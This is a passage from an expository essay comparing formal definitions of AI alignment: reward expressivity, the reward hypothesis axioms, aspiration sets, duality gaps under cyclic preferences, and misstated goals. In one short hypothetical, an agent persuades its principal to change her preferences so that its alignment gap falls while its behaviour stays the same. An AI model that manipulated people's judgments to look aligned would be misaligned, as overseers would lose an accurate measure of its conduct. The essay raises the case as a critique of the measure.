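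Such failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It has to run on all the relevant environments together, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments but not by the same reward function in both.

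In another of their counterexamples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. This counterexample matters less here because the every-state criterion also compares values in that state.

### When a reward function exists

The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward function represents the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

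1. *Completeness*: any two distributions are comparable, though the principal may be indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
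5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic theorem, which yields a utility $u$ for whole histories. We can always turn $u$ into a reward by paying the agent the change in $u$ at each step, but that payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. This is why, as *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, the classic theorem doesn't show that Markov rewards can express all reasonable preferences. The fifth axiom closes the distance. In terms of utility, it requires

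$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

A first step can weaken or cancel a preference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. The principal who wants one careful run and one quick run breaks this rule, because she prefers a quick afternoon after a careful morning and a careful afternoon after a quick one.

Letting the state record the morning's run fixes this. A reward of 1 for an afternoon run of the other kind, and 0 for everything else, then expresses her goal, and the policy gap works as before. The definition therefore still holds, but with a different $R$ and a larger set of states. The number of extra states depends on how much the agent has to remember. One run is easy to record, but a goal that depends on the whole history needs a new state for every history.

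The theorem also allows the discount to vary from step to step, but the machine has a single $\gamma$. A principal can therefore satisfy all five axioms and still need a more general model than the one in the example.

### Limits and risk

More memory doesn't help a principal whose preferences violate independence. Suppose she wants as much output as possible but rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance of a breakdown. Plan A yields 12 with a 2% chance of a breakdown, and plan B yields 10 with none, so she chooses B. Now suppose a coin toss decides between her chosen plan and a third plan that yields 5 with no chance of a breakdown. She now chooses A, because it gives an expected output of 8.5 with a 1% chance of a breakdown, while B gives only 7.5. No utility function has an expected value that fits both choices, even if it depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues use a similar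 example to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the axiom as a restriction on which goals count and notes that it excludes attitudes to risk that many people have, though some would call a principal who violates it irrational. If we accept the principal's goal as it is, an aligned policy must respect the limit and have a value within ε of the best policy that does. Checking only the gap in value would wrongly accept plan A, which breaks the limit but has a gap of −2 because its value is higher than that of the best permitted plan.

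Risk aversion is a subtler case. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. The principal scores a policy by its average total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy chooses the opposite of the first amount, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the first amount to the state.

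That gives the right optimum but the wrong gaps. With equal chances and a penalty of three times the variance, the scores are:

| Policy | Possible totals | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the opposite | 1 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Copy the first payment | 0 or 2 | −2 | 3 |

Always choosing 1 is a mistake only after a payment of 1, and always choosing 0 only after a payment of 0, so copying makes both mistakes. Under any reward function, its gap would therefore be the sum of the other two, 1.5, whatever the state records. Exact alignment is still possible in this example with a suitable $R$, but for positive ε we have to measure the gap in the risk-adjusted score itself. This works because a gap requires only a number for each policy, but we can no longer use the Bellman equations or write the gap as a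 sum of one-step gaps.

### Goals that don't maximise anything

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents for goals of another kind. The agent tracks one or more measured quantities, and more of a quantity isn't assumed to be better. The principal specifies an *aspiration set* $\mathcal{E}$, a convex set of acceptable expected totals. A policy fulfils the aspiration if

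$$V^\pi(s_0) \in \mathcal{E},$$

where $V^\pi(s_0)$ is now a list of expected totals, one for each quantity. One of their examples is an order for ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, at no more than one euro each.

A natural counterpart of the policy gap is the distance from $V^\pi(s_0)$ to the nearest point of the set. This distance is zero exactly when the policy fulfils the aspiration. With several quantities, a nonzero distance depends on their units, so somebody has to decide how many euros of overspending are as bad as one missing apple.

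Suppose the machine runs for ten steps from W, its reward is the number of crates of parts it produces, and nothing is discounted. The expected total can be anything from 2 (taking the shortcut at once) to 11 (nine careful runs and then the shortcut). If the principal asks for 9.5 crates, five careful runs and five quick ones meet the target. Always running carefully delivers 10, which misses the target by producing 0.5 too many.

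An agent can also average 9.5 crates by following the 11-crate plan with probability 5/6 and the 2-crate plan otherwise. This policy hits the target exactly but always breaks the machine, so hitting a target is no safer in itself than maximising. Dima and colleagues claim that targets have an advantage because many policies hit the same one, which lets the designer choose among them by safety criteria. The principal can also rule out the gamble by adding a second target of zero breakdowns.

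Their algorithm updates the aspiration after each step. After three careful runs, 6.5 crates remain to be made in seven steps. This is possible without a breakdown because seven more such runs can yield anything from 6.3 to 7. At each step, the agent chooses among actions that keep the remaining target within reach. Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm fulfils any feasible aspiration if the model of the environment is correct and the agent can never return to an earlier state. The ten-step machine meets the second condition if the state includes the time.

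No reward function can express a target of 9.5 crates on average. Delivering 9 crates and delivering 10 miss the target equally, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them meets it. This violates the independence axiom, under which the toss would be no better than either option. If the principal instead wants each batch to be close to 9.5 crates, the state can record the crates made so far, and the agent can lose reward at the end in proportion to the total's distance from 9.5. This gives an ordinary objective with an ordinary policy gap. A designer should therefore find out whether the target applies to each outcome or only to the average before giving up on $R$.

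Another reason Dima and colleagues give for avoiding maximisation is that maximising a wrong objective often leads to extreme actions. This is an argument about how to build agents when $R$ may be slightly wrong, so it doesn't show that the principal's own goal lacks an optimum.

### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose three owners share the machine and compare ways of running it. The options are always careful, always quick, and alternating between the two.

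| Owner | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | careful | quick | alternating |
| 2 | quick | alternating | careful |
| 3 | alternating | careful | quick |

Two of the three owners prefer careful to quick, two prefer quick to alternating, and two prefer alternating to careful. Each owner's preferences are consistent, but if a random owner judges each comparison, the more likely answers form a cycle. This violates transitivity, so no value function ranks the options as the majority does.

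Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey methods that treat such comparisons as a game between two policies. The payoff $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the probability that people prefer the first policy's output, minus one half. An aligned policy is a *Nash equilibrium* of this game, which means that no rival beats it more than half the time. The *duality gap* measures how far a policy falls short:

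$$\text{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi) - \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi,\pi_2).$$

The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero only at equilibrium. An agent that always chooses the careful method loses to the alternating method two times in three, so $J$ is 1/6 for the best rival and −1/6 for the agent, and the duality gap is 1/3. An agent that picks among the three methods with equal probability breaks even against every rival, so its gap is zero.

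The measure is a close relative of the policy gap. If people's comparisons did come from a value function, and the payoff were the difference in value, the duality gap would be

$$\big(V^* - V^\pi\big) - \big(V^\pi - V^*\big) = 2\,\big(V^* - V^\pi\big),$$

exactly twice the policy gap. When preferences go in circles, the second definition has no $V^*$ to use but the first still works.

However, win rates don't measure how much is at stake. If all three owners slightly prefer careful to quick, "always quick" has a duality gap of 1. If they all regard the shortcut as a disaster, an agent that takes it also has a duality gap of 1, even though the policy gaps in the original table are 1 and 8. An agent can also be unbeaten only because the available alternatives are bad.

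The training objective usually penalises departures from a reference model, and Cai and colleagues include that penalty in $J$. The guarantee of winning at least half of all comparisons applies to the objective without the penalty. A heavy penalty keeps the equilibrium close to the reference model whatever people prefer, so a duality gap of zero is then weak evidence of what they want.

### Objectives stated under mistaken expectations

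A principal can have an expressible goal and still state the wrong one because she misunderstands the agent. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) studies this in a deterministic setting without rewards, where a goal is a set of facts that should be true at the end. Let $G^H$ be the goal she states and $G^*$ the goal she has. The stated goal is *misaligned* if the agent has some plan that achieves $G^H$ but not $G^*$.

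In one example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. She wants good tea, but the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and she didn't think to exclude them. She also suggests that the robot climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves, not realizing that it can't climb.

The robot can't copy the plan, but it can still learn from it. It works out where the plan would lead if the user's beliefs about the robot were true. That outcome includes tea made from good leaves and a ladder by the cupboard, and the real goal must be some part of it. The robot then asks which of these facts matter and looks for its own way to bring them about. Asking only "Is tea all you want?" would probably fail, because people don't mention what they can't imagine going wrong. In the paper's example, nobody would think to specify that tea needs water.

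The machine's shortcut creates the same problem. A principal who doesn't know about the shortcut may ask for two crates as soon as possible, expecting two careful runs. The agent uses it to deliver both crates in one step, which breaks the machine. The agent could have worked out from her beliefs that she expected the machine to still work afterward.

This objection does not undermine the policy gap, because $G^*$ is a goal like any other and a reward for reaching $G^*$ would express it. But the objection does change how to find $R$. An instruction reflects both the person's aims and her beliefs about the agent, so a learner that ignores those beliefs may infer the wrong objective from a sincere instruction. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the robot knows what the user believes about it, but in practice those beliefs may be as hard to learn as the goal.

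Their definition is also stricter than $\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)$ in one respect, since it counts every plan that achieves the stated goal, including wasteful ones that the agent would never choose. If only poor tea is possible, the request is misaligned by their definition, but an agent that makes poor tea has a policy gap of zero because nothing better was achievable.

### Preferences as the wrong target

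In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the idea that aligning with a person means satisfying their preferences. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and that these preferences change with time and context. They also argue that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that a person may have no rate at which they would trade one for another. The person's preferences then violate completeness, because for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent between the two.

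Incompleteness has a fairly simple formal substitute. Suppose the principal cares about output and about quiet, and won't put them on one scale:

| Policy in W | Output | Quiet | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 10 | 5 | 0 and 3 |
| Always quick | 9 | 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Shortcut at once | 2 | 1 | 8 and 7 |

The gap becomes a pair of numbers. We can reject the shortcut because it is worse than the others on both numbers, but the definition doesn't determine whether the careful or the quick option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities with several components among the alternatives to a single reward. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make the trade-offs.

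Changing preferences are harder to accommodate. Suppose an agent that always chooses quick runs persuades the principal that they are as good as careful ones. Its gap falls from 1 to 0, though its behavior hasn't changed. Fixing $R$ on the first day would prevent this, but it would also ignore any good reasons she later had for changing her mind. The definition must also specify which changes count, because no choice of $R$ does so.

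Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. They offer this as a research agenda and don't give a measure to replace the gap.

The old framework can express part of such a standard. If the standard specifies which actions are permitted in each state, the earlier reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for others expresses it. As long as the agent can always comply, the policy gap is then the expected discounted number of breaches. For an operator who must never take the shortcut and must always repair a blocked machine, a gap of zero means full compliance. But taking the shortcut immediately counts as one breach, while idling in X forever counts as ten, so the more destructive agent has the smaller gap. Anyone willing to tolerate breaches has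 to weigh them against each other, which brings back the trade-offs the standard was meant to avoid. A standard such as "be considerate" also doesn't specify which actions are permitted in each state.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, separate the normative question of which values to encode, and who may decide, from the technical question of how to build a system that follows them. A defender of the policy gap can use this distinction to argue that the gap is only a technical measure of how far an agent falls short once somebody has settled the values. That is a fair reply to the complaint that $R$ might contain the wrong values, but it is weaker against incommensurability, because requiring a single $R$ already rules out some answers to the normative question.

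LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, finds the division unhelpful by itself, since calling a question normative doesn't answer it. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it, and counts a system with a perfectly specified objective as misaligned if nobody can effectively monitor or verify what it does. Such a system could have a policy gap of zero, and no other $R$ would capture the fault, because it lies in what the principal can know.

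Gabriel and Ghazavi describe compassion and care as standing dispositions, which depend on what an agent would do across many circumstances, not just in one environment. If a disposition is only a pattern of behaviour, the policy gap can cover it by including a family of environments, as in the work on goal misgeneralisation. But if compassion also requires acting for the right reasons, two agents with identical policies in every environment could differ in compassion, and no measure of their policies would detect the difference.
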